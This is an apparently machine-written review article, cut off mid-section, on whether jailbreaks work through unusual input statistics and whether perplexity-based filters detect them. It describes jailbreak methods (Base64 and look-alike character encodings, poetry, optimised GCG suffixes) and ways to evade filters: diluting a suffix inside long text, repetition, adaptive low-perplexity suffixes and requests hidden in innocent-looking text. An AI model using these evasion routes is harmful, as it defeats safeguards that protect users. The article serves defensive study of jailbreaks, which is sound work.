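# Whether unusual input statistics explain jailbreaks and can be used to detect them

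## The theory that unusual text escapes safety training

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text before it. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large and varied collection of web pages, books and computer code. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The training that teaches it to refuse is called safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

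Some jailbreaks append an optimised suffix to a request, a string, usually gibberish, chosen by a search algorithm to prevent refusal. Others, called fluent jailbreaks, use ordinary language, such as role-play or a fictional frame. A common theory is that all jailbreaks work because their text is improbable, so safety training never covered it. The theory also has practical appeal, because anyone with a language model can measure how improbable a prompt is and might therefore catch jailbreaks without understanding them.

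Pretraining uses far more data than safety training. *Apertus* (2025) reports pretraining an open multilingual model on 15 trillion tokens, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for Trinity Large. Safety sets contain thousands of examples. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used a default tuning set of 10,000 records, half of them about safety. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes research models pretrained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, then tuned on a mix that drew a tenth of its prompts from a pool of 183,000 safety prompts. Even if each of those prompts and its answer totaled a thousand tokens, the whole pool would be less than a five-hundredth the size of the smaller pretraining set.

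### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the theory its most careful form in *Jailbroken*, where they proposed a cause called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model learns to handle kinds of text on which it was never trained to refuse. It answers harmful requests written in those kinds of text because its abilities carry over to them without its refusal training. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn Base64 from pretraining text, but Wei and colleagues reasoned that safety training probably contains no requests written in it. A harmful request in Base64 would therefore be far out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data in a given reference set, which here is the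 safety-training data.

To work as a jailbreak, unusual text must fall outside what safety training covered but still be readable by the model. Popular versions of the theory tend to omit the second condition. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models in the study, mostly could not read the Base64 attack, and 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor answers to the request. GPT-4 could decode the same text and sometimes complied. So the theory does not imply that stranger text always helps an attacker more. It also implies that new abilities create new gaps unless safety training keeps pace, which is why Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

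Wei and colleagues propose a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that the model can't refuse without violating the first two goals. Such a prompt doesn't need unusual text. To check this, Wei and colleagues compared one attack of this kind with a near-copy that replaced the operative phrase with a neutral greeting, and success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Both versions are ordinary English, so rare wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

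The direct evidence for mismatched generalization is more limited than its reputation suggests. The main comparison tested each attack on 32 harmful prompts. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 complied with three of them (9%), compared with one when the requests were unaltered. Claude v1.3 complied with none in either case. A fuller version of the attack, which also changed the form of the answer, reached 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. The most successful attack on GPT-4, at 94%, combined methods drawn from both proposed causes. These higher figures do not isolate the effect of unusual input. Wei and colleagues also could not inspect either company's safety data, and they wrote that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

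Researchers still use this division. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by the same two causes. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the Base64 attack had limited effectiveness on the newer open models that could decode it.

Other encodings have moved refusal rates in both directions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. When look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters, the models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests. Mistral-7B refused 91%, up from 38% in plain text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests, but also 99% of the harmless ones. Bold letters from the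 mathematical part of the character set had the opposite effect on Tülu-3-8B, lowering its refusals of harmful requests from 95% in plain text to 44%. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals rather than successful attacks, so not every request that got past refusal was a successful jailbreak. They also found that on two of the four models, the instructions wrapped around the text blurred the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and the unusual characters added little to this effect.

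*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) disputes this theory. It concludes from how attacks transfer between models that their success points to a deeper flaw in how models represent context, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize.

### The simpler version

A looser form of the theory claims only that strange text escapes refusal. It drops both the rival cause and the requirement that the model can read the text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the possible causes of attacks. On this account, models see too few uncommon examples in training, so unusual or outlier words in a prompt can trigger harmful output.

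*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a jailbreak as a prompt that is out of distribution "in a broad sense" relative to safety training. Its examples range from Base64 to putting a request in the past tense. Past-tense English is ordinary text, so the description fits that example only if "out of distribution" is read very broadly. A commenter adds that gibberish jailbreaks are easier to detect because they have high perplexity.

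News coverage of poetry jailbreaks brought the theory to a wider public. In late 2025 Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University in Rome and the think tank DexAI, reported that harmful requests in verse got past the refusals of all 25 chatbots it tested, with varying success. WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) described optimised suffixes as extra junk that confuses the AI, and quoted the lab's description of poetry as language in "unpredictable, low-probability sequences". Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that a suffix may surprise the AI much as experimental poetry surprises people.

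This explanation was conjecture, and the people offering it mostly said so. Pierucci told DW that the team was still trying to find out whether verse, rhyme or metaphor made the poems effective. WIRED called the low-probability account a pretty way of saying that the lab does not know. The researchers said poetry should not work, because it is still natural language and differs only modestly from prose. Neither article reports a measurement of how improbable the poems were.

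### Surprisal and perplexity

The usual measurement starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gave to a token, given the text before it. A token the model thought certain has a surprisal of zero, and the value climbs as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

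If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, their surprisals in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61. The average is 2.25, and the exponential of that is about 9.5. This means the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among nine or ten equally likely tokens.

The fourth token accounts for about half of the total surprisal. Without it, the perplexity would be 4.3. But if twenty predictable tokens follow, each with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity of the whole text drops to 2.6 and the odd token has much less effect on the average. This dilution affects perplexity filters, which block a prompt when its perplexity passes a threshold.

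Perplexity also depends on both the text and the model. A model trained on different data would assign different probabilities to the same four tokens. Perplexity does not measure harm, so a polite request for something dangerous can score much lower than a harmless list of part numbers.

### Unusual relative to what?

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously and may believe they have solved a general problem when their result holds only for one kind of shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, likewise requires a well-defined reference distribution for the application. At least four reference distributions are relevant to jailbreaks, and a polite request in a minor language can be ordinary under one and very unusual under another.

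Pretraining text is the broadest standard for judging whether a request is unusual. If the pretraining data included enough text in the request's language, the request is ordinary by this standard, and the pretrained model will tend to assign it low perplexity.

Mismatched generalization is a claim about the safety-training data, which are far narrower than the pretraining data. A request that is common in pretraining may be rare in safety training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes existing safety data as centred on English language and culture. Outsiders can seldom check how rare a request is in a commercial model's safety-training data, because they cannot see the data.

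A third standard for what counts as unusual is a service's normal traffic, which varies by service. A bank's chatbot in the country where people speak the language receives such requests all day, while a coding assistant with mostly English-speaking users may never have received one. Anyone who sets a filter's threshold from past prompts is using this standard.

The last level is the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token as it processes text. Researchers can check whether these vectors resemble the ones that everyday prompts produce. Text that looks ordinary on the page might still produce unusual activations. Work on refusal inside models belongs to this level, including work on the refusal direction, whose strength controls whether a model refuses.

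Whether text counts as unusual depends on what it is compared with. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) builds a detector by comparing a pretrained model, which represents human language in general, with a fine-tuned one, which represents a narrow domain. The kind of difference also matters. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background shift, roughly a change of style or setting, from semantic shift, a change in meaning. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, scores based on language-model probability detected background shift better than scores based on a classifier's confidence, but detected semantic shift less well. A harmful request in plain prose differs from a harmless one mainly in meaning, so this result gives some reason to expect perplexity to detect such requests poorly, even before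 testing it on jailbreaks.

Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence that text is unusual relative to one set of data as evidence that it is unusual relative to another. For example, several role-play jailbreaks in the study by Wei and colleagues worked on GPT-4, while Claude v1.3 refused every one, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. The prompts were identical, but the models' safety data probably differed, and a perplexity score for the prompt alone could not have detected that difference.

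### Three claims to test

The theory bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that unusual text causes a model to comply. A test of this must keep the harmful request the same and vary only how unusual the wording is, while ensuring that the model can still understand it. If compliance stays flat as the wording becomes more unusual, or if refusal rises, as it did for Mistral-7B, that is evidence against the claim. A successful fluent jailbreak shows only that high perplexity is unnecessary, because its text could still be rare in the safety data.

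A weaker, predictive claim is that more unusual jailbreak attempts succeed more often, whether or not their unusualness is the cause. Success is measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as having produced the harmful answer. A fair test compares attempts of the same type, because gibberish suffixes and role-play differ in much more than perplexity. If the success rate stayed flat or fell as perplexity rose within each type, the claim would be false.

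The theory's claim about detection is that a score for unusualness separates jailbreaks from legitimate prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes this as the assumption that attacks occupy a high-perplexity tail apart from benign traffic. A common measure of the separation is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random legitimate prompt, where 0.5 is chance. An AUROC near 0.5 would count against the claim, as would a high false-positive rate (the share of legitimate prompts flagged) at every threshold strict enough to stop a useful share of attacks. A detector that does well on both measures can still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the filter and chooses inputs that pass it.

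A filter can detect jailbreaks by their unusual text even if the unusual text isn't why they work. A search algorithm that selects strings only for preventing refusal doesn't favor readable ones, so its suffixes may be gibberish as a by-product, and a filter could catch them by that feature even if it contributes nothing to their effect. Detection can also fail when the theory is right. If a harmful request in a minor language succeeds because safety training never covered the language, a filter tuned to a service where people write in that language every day will let the request through.

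## What probability theory says about flagging improbable text

Some weaknesses of perplexity filters follow from the mathematics alone, before anyone tests the filters on real attacks.

### Averaging hides short anomalies

Predictable text dilutes a whole suffix just as it dilutes a single odd token. If a prompt has two parts, its log perplexity is the average of the log perplexities of the parts, weighted by their lengths. For a request of n₁ tokens with perplexity P₁, followed by a suffix of n₂ tokens with perplexity P₂:

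ln P = (n₁ ln P₁ + n₂ ln P₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The formula is exact if P₂ is the suffix's perplexity with the request as context, and approximate if the model scores the suffix by itself.

Suppose a gibberish suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 follows a 15-token request with a perplexity of 20. The natural logarithms of the two perplexities are 8.52 and 3.00. Their average, weighted by token count, is 6.15, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 470. A filter with a threshold of 100 would block it. Now suppose the same suffix follows 980 tokens of text with a perplexity of 20. The weighted average falls to 3.11 and the perplexity to about 22. The suffix has raised the perplexity by only about two points, and ordinary prompts differ from one another by much more than that.

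The LessWrong post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* describes this effect in real attack prompts. It uses the small language model GPT-2 to repeat perplexity measurements by Alon and Kamfonas, in which shorter attack prompts had higher perplexity. A simulation using only the lengths and perplexities of the request and the suffix closely reproduced the pattern. As prompts approached 1,000 tokens, those with optimised suffixes became hard to distinguish from those with a meaningless placeholder in the same position.

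Windowed perplexity avoids the dilution by computing perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and using the highest value as the prompt's score. In the example, a 20-token window that lines up with the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, however long the rest of the prompt is. If the windows don't overlap, the suffix may fall half in one window and half in the next. Each then has a perplexity of about 316, still far above the surrounding text's 20. With ten-token windows, at least one window always lies entirely inside the suffix.

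Scoring a prompt in short windows makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any one window can trigger the filter. If one ordinary 20-token window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, and windows vary independently, a legitimate 1,000-token prompt, which has 50 windows, has about a 5% chance of containing at least one that does. Shorter windows also give noisier scores, and with only one token per window, a single rare surname can determine the score.

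### Improbable text and atypical text

A language model rarely generates the most probable text it could, yet a filter that flags only high perplexity treats that text as the most ordinary. The entropy at each step is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's predictions. Some tokens turn out more surprising than that and others less, and over a long text the differences nearly cancel. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that, for language models in general, the log perplexity of a generated text under the model that wrote it converges to the average entropy of the model's predictions over that text as the text grows. Texts whose log perplexity is within a small margin of that average form the model's typical set.

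Their toy example is a model with two tokens. At each step it repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Its typical texts switch about once every ten tokens and have a perplexity of about 1.38. A text that never switches has a perplexity of 1.11 and is the most probable text of its length, but the model would produce 100 tokens without a switch only about once in 38,000 tries. A text that switches at every step has a perplexity of 10. Both texts are atypical, but a filter that looks only for high perplexity would miss the one that never switches.

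Repetition can have a similar effect in real language models. A string of nonsense has high surprisal the first time, but after a few copies the model can predict the rest from context. Suppose ten nonsense tokens average 8.5 in surprisal at first and 0.1 in each of nineteen repeats. The perplexity of all 200 tokens is then about 1.7, far below that of normal prose. In the LessWrong measurements, harmful requests followed by a row of repeated punctuation marks had low perplexity, although few people would call them normal text.

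A filter could instead test for typicality, flagging text whose average surprisal is too far from the entropy in either direction. But the convergence result covers only text that the model wrote, and people write most prompts. When Mudireddy and colleagues scored an excerpt from a *Harper's Magazine* article with Llama 3.1 8B, its log perplexity was several standard deviations above the entropy. Text from a different AI model also scored too high. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* scored too low, because Llama had memorized them. Llama's average entropy on the *Alice* passage was only 0.11 bits per token, and the log perplexity was even lower.

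A strict typicality test would flag all four texts, though none of them is an attack. The standard deviation shrinks as a text gets longer, so a gap of several standard deviations can still be small per token, and a looser threshold might pass the *Harper's* article. Theory doesn't provide that threshold for human writing, so whoever runs the filter has to find it by scoring legitimate prompts. Mudireddy and colleagues also showed that the typical set becomes a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts as length grows, so texts that are atypical for a particular model are not rare.

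### When unfamiliar data looks more probable

Early work on image models showed that low probability can be an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood the models gave to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers absent from the training data. They used bits per dimension, a kind of average surprisal over the numbers that make up an image, so lower values mean higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.39, a higher likelihood than the 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59.

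Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs in all three model families tested. One of these, PixelCNN, is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. Averaging five separately trained models of another family made almost no difference. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

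Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple statistics of the images. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the pixels in the house-number images vary less around those averages, so they fall near the middle of the range the model learned, where likelihood is high. If so, fading an image's colors toward gray should raise its likelihood, and it did. They concluded that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than what the images showed.

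The first reply came from much the same team. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that the house numbers were probable but atypical. They compared the models to a bell curve in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the center, but in d dimensions nearly all random samples lie about √d standard deviations away from it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, that distance would be about 55 standard deviations. A model like this could assign a plain gray image a higher density than any other image and still never generate one.

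One test flags a batch of images if its average surprisal is too far above or below the average for the training data. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged every batch of ten house-number images and about 1% of normal batches, but it flagged only 42% of house-number batches when they contained two images. Larger batches don't always help. A model trained on photographs of faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same spread of likelihoods as faces, so no test of likelihood alone could separate them. Prompts have an advantage here because the many tokens in a single prompt can serve as a batch, but this helps only if the whole prompt is abnormal.

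A second response was to compare two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) divided the likelihood from the main model by the likelihood from a background model trained on scrambled data, so that general statistics shared by both would cancel. On DNA sequences this raised the AUROC to 0.755 but still left many errors. The detector described earlier that compares a pretrained language model with a fine-tuned one uses the same principle.

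*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argued that an imperfect model should be expected to assign high likelihood to data unlike its training data. If the training data form two separate clusters and the model can fit only one broad hump, the hump peaks in the empty space between them. More elaborate tests of likelihood did not fix this. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argued that even a perfect model would not be enough, because density values depend on the coordinates used to represent the data.

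Le Lan and Dinh's objection is weaker for text because tokens are discrete, and relabeling them doesn't change the probability of a sequence. Perplexity still depends on representation, though less, because it is an average per token and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The dispute over images is still open. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) notes that later work contested the typical-set explanation, and *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons for the failure unresolved. One fairly consistent pattern, described in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), is that models tend to give higher likelihood to unfamiliar data that are "simpler" than the training data. None of these experiments involved jailbreaks, so applying the pattern to prompts is only an analogy.

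### Surprisal minus entropy

The LessWrong post proposes a score for each token that takes the model's own uncertainty into account. It subtracts the entropy before the token from the token's surprisal, then divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size:

S₂ = (surprisal − entropy) / ln(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the divisor is 10.8. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand has a surprisal of 9.2. If the model's prediction was concentrated on a few tokens, with an entropy of 1, the score is 0.76. If the prediction was spread over many tokens, with an entropy of 7, the same surprisal gives a score of 0.20. The score averages zero for text sampled from the model, because entropy is by definition the expected surprisal. In effect, the score applies the idea of typicality one token at a time.

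The author found that surprisal tended to follow entropy in normal text, giving scores near zero, while tokens in an optimised suffix often scored between 0.5 and 1. The suffix tokens were very improbable even where GPT-2's predictions had low entropy. The evidence is limited, consisting mainly of plots for a well-known attack prompt. The author reports no detection rate or false-positive rate and leaves tests on other models and texts to future work.

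*Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) independently supports the reasoning, though not this use of it. To infer whether a model saw a text during pretraining, it looks for tokens that have low probability at points of low entropy. It argues that a low probability means little where entropy is high.

A larger test used entropy without surprisal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, observed that optimised suffixes often produce a lasting rise in entropy, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt is unremarkable. Their detector first measures the model's usual entropy on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before the user's message. It then adds each token's deviation from that baseline in the user's message to a running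 total, which can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A brief spike soon fades from the total, so the detector mainly responds to long runs of raised entropy, even if the rise is slight.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the entropy detector on 1,012 attacks with optimised suffixes, many of them fluent, and 1,012 harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.88, while the perplexity of the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The perplexity result is weak evidence about everyday traffic, because they chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. On F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, the entropy detector scored 0.82 and the best windowed perplexity filter 0.74. Since half the prompts were attacks, flagging everything would score 0.67, so using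 windows helped little on these attacks.

The LessWrong score gives improbable tokens less weight when entropy is high, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat sustained high entropy as the warning sign, so the two methods can disagree. A fluent suffix that keeps the model uncertain could set off their detector and still look normal on the LessWrong score. Gibberish in a context where the model is confident could look abnormal on the LessWrong score without setting off their detector. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measures entropy at intermediate layers to test whether its pattern across a prompt is more informative than its average.

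### Detecting attacks and resisting them

Defenders often assume that detecting an attack is easier than handling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, examined this assumption for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

The proof concerns a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. Suppose it labels a clean input correctly, and for every altered version within a distance ε it either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every version within ε/2. The classifier runs the detector and copies its label if there is one. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and copies that label.

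The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts it. The label is also always right, because whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, and so at most ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Tramèr also proved a converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

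The result holds only if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The search is usually far too slow to run, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier or rule out a good detector. But the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits classifiers' robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Spectacular results from a detector therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification, and deserve as much suspicion as a direct claim of one.

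Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations of a size at which the best known classifier reached 30%. The reported results were this high mainly because most of the teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector. Many of these detectors used simple statistical tests, which are unlikely to produce such a large advance in robustness.

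Jailbreaks don't fit the theorem's conditions well. Distance could be measured by the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Adding a 20-token suffix would then put a prompt at distance 20 from the original request. But the theorem also assumes that every input within that distance should get the same label, and 20 changes are enough to turn a short harmful request into a harmless one. A role-play jailbreak may have no nearby original. For prompts, Tramèr's reduction gives a reason to ask whether a detector's developers tried adaptive attacks, but it doesn't prove that detection must fail.

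### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on prompt filters. They assume that innocent prompts come from a source with high entropy, meaning that it can produce a great many different prompts. They also assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect its weights. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter itself safe. The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, since one that blocked everything would be trivially safe.

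The proof also needs a cryptographic assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The version in the main proof relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but decades of experience support the assumption.

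Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues show that there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it that no sufficiently fast filter can reliably tell from innocent ones. A language model uses random bits to choose each token, and a carefully designed sampling method allows someone else to recover those bits from the finished text. An encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key, so replacing the random bits with an encrypted harmful request produces a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The special model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle to get the key, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter can't decrypt the request because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

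To a fast filter, the harmful prompts are nearly indistinguishable from ordinary output of the innocent source, so windowed perplexity, typicality and surprisal minus entropy fail just as perplexity does. So does any other quick calculation on the text, including those not yet invented. In stronger versions of the theorem, the model cooperates with attackers through a secret or public key, and the result extends to any filter that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of practical computation.

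Ball and colleagues prove that at least one model exists that no fast filter can protect, but the weak point of this result is that they built the model for the purpose. It behaves like the original model on almost every harmless prompt but contains a routine for recovering hidden bits and solving puzzles. They admit that this behavior may be contrived, but point out that flaws once thought artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

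That conclusion is sound in that no developer can guarantee that a fast prompt filter will protect every possible model from every possible prompt. But the theorem does not estimate how many jailbreaks a filter would miss on an existing model. The gibberish suffixes and role-play prompts that people send to chatbots are not encrypted messages hidden in perfectly ordinary text, and many have features that a fast filter could detect. The proof also does not rule out filters with about as much computing power as the model or detectors that read the model's internal activations.

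## Laboratory tests of perplexity filters

Researchers began testing perplexity filters on real attacks in the summer of 2023, soon after the release of GCG, a search algorithm that made optimised suffixes easy to produce. Early filters caught nearly all of these suffixes. Researchers later studied whether a filter still works against an attacker who designs suffixes to pass it.

### Perplexity combined with length

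In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of three groups of prompts. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG, covering 67 harmful requests, and collected 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. They also took about 175,000 normal prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and Python coding tasks. Two-thirds of the normal prompts came from a single dataset of instructions. They acknowledged that data closer to real use would have been better.

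Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and every working suffix scored above 200. The human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as normal text. But some normal prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, so GPT-2 had little context for predicting the next token. A few one-word messages, such as "Yes" and "Continue", had no perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from.

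High-scoring normal prompts are a serious problem for a simple threshold because attacks are rare, making up less than 1% of all prompts in this study. The test set contained about 26,000 normal prompts and 359 machine-made attacks, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the normal prompts would raise about 260 false alarms.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on two numbers, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. A suffix attack contains a complete request plus a long suffix, so it is both improbable and fairly long, while the most improbable normal prompts were mostly short. The classifier learned to flag prompts with both traits. In the test set, it caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written ones.

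To compare the classifier with a plain threshold, they used the F2 score, which gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. If P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacks caught:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The best plain perplexity threshold, about 1,000, had an F2 score of 87.2%, and the classifier had 94.2%. Without the human-written jailbreaks, the scores rose to 91.6% and 99.1%. Across all attacks, the classifier caught 355 of 382, a recall of 0.93. Together with its F2 score, this implies a precision above 0.99, or about one false alarm among all the normal test prompts.

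That is an excellent result, but only for one kind of attack. Alon and Kamfonas trained and tested the classifier on suffixes from the same algorithm with its default settings. Jailbreaks in general do not share the length of those suffixes, and they did not test suffixes of other lengths or from other algorithms.

They also labeled prompts by intent, so an attack counted as an attack even if it didn't work on any model. This makes sense for detection, since a company may want to know about failed attempts too. But the study therefore can't show whether attacks with more improbable text succeed more often.

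GCG starts its search from a placeholder of 20 exclamation marks. Prompts that still contained it had a perplexity below 18 and failed as jailbreaks, so Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as attacks. The algorithm had not yet selected any tokens for their effect, so we can't conclude that the placeholder failed because it was predictable.

### A strict threshold

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested filters on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters. They computed perplexity with the models themselves rather than with GPT-2. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore passed all of those requests when they had no suffix, leaving the model to refuse them. A second filter applied the same rule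 to perplexity computed over 10-token windows.

The plain filter let through 1% of the suffix attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four models, and the windowed filter stopped every attack. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. The results for the other three models are less informative. Attacks on ChatGLM and MPT rarely succeeded even without a filter, with success rates of 4% and 12%. Falcon answered 78% of the harmful requests with no suffix and 70% with one, so an attacker didn't need a suffix.

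The filters also flagged many legitimate prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. Jain and colleagues judged it untenable to lose about one in ten ordinary requests. The rate depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the same instructions with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco.

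These false positives show that perplexity has little to do with harm. The threshold was the score of the most improbable harmful request, so about 6% of everyday instructions were more improbable than any harmful request in the collection.

Jain and colleagues suggested that a filter could send suspicious prompts to another defense instead of blocking them. For one such defense, they had a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually removed the suffix. On Vicuna, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt reduced the quality of answers to normal instructions by about 10% to 15%. If the system paraphrased only flagged prompts, most users would notice no change, and a false alarm would lead to a somewhat worse answer rather than a refusal.

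They then tested an adaptive attacker by making GCG also optimize for low perplexity. GCG could not achieve both goals. As they put more weight on low perplexity, the attack soon worked no better than the request alone. At the highest weight at which the attack still had any effect, nearly all of its prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

Shorter suffixes were a partial exception. With 10 tokens instead of 20, the adaptive attack succeeded 52% of the time on average, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. These are separate rates, so at most 32% of attempts could have both passed the filter and worked, which is still too many to call the filter secure.

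Jain and colleagues limited the attacker to 513,000 model evaluations, the number used in the original GCG experiments. They noted that such attacks already take five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They argued that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack requires, even if a determined attacker could still get through. They also warned that better search algorithms for text might soon appear.

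### A loose threshold and stronger attacks

Two years later, a stronger search algorithm did get past perplexity filters. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, began by building a filter without a neural network. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurred in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. For convenience one can call these word pairs, though many tokens are only parts of words. The counts give the probability of a token b after a token a:

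P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

They added one to every count so that a pair absent from the data would not have a probability of zero. The filter scores every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt by computing perplexity from the probabilities of the stretch's seven pairs.

The filter blocks a prompt if any stretch of it scores above 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold because 99.9% of the stretches in held-out text fall below it. The filter also passed about 99.9% of a separate set of 27,630 ordinary instructions, but it blocks far more prompts in some languages other than English.

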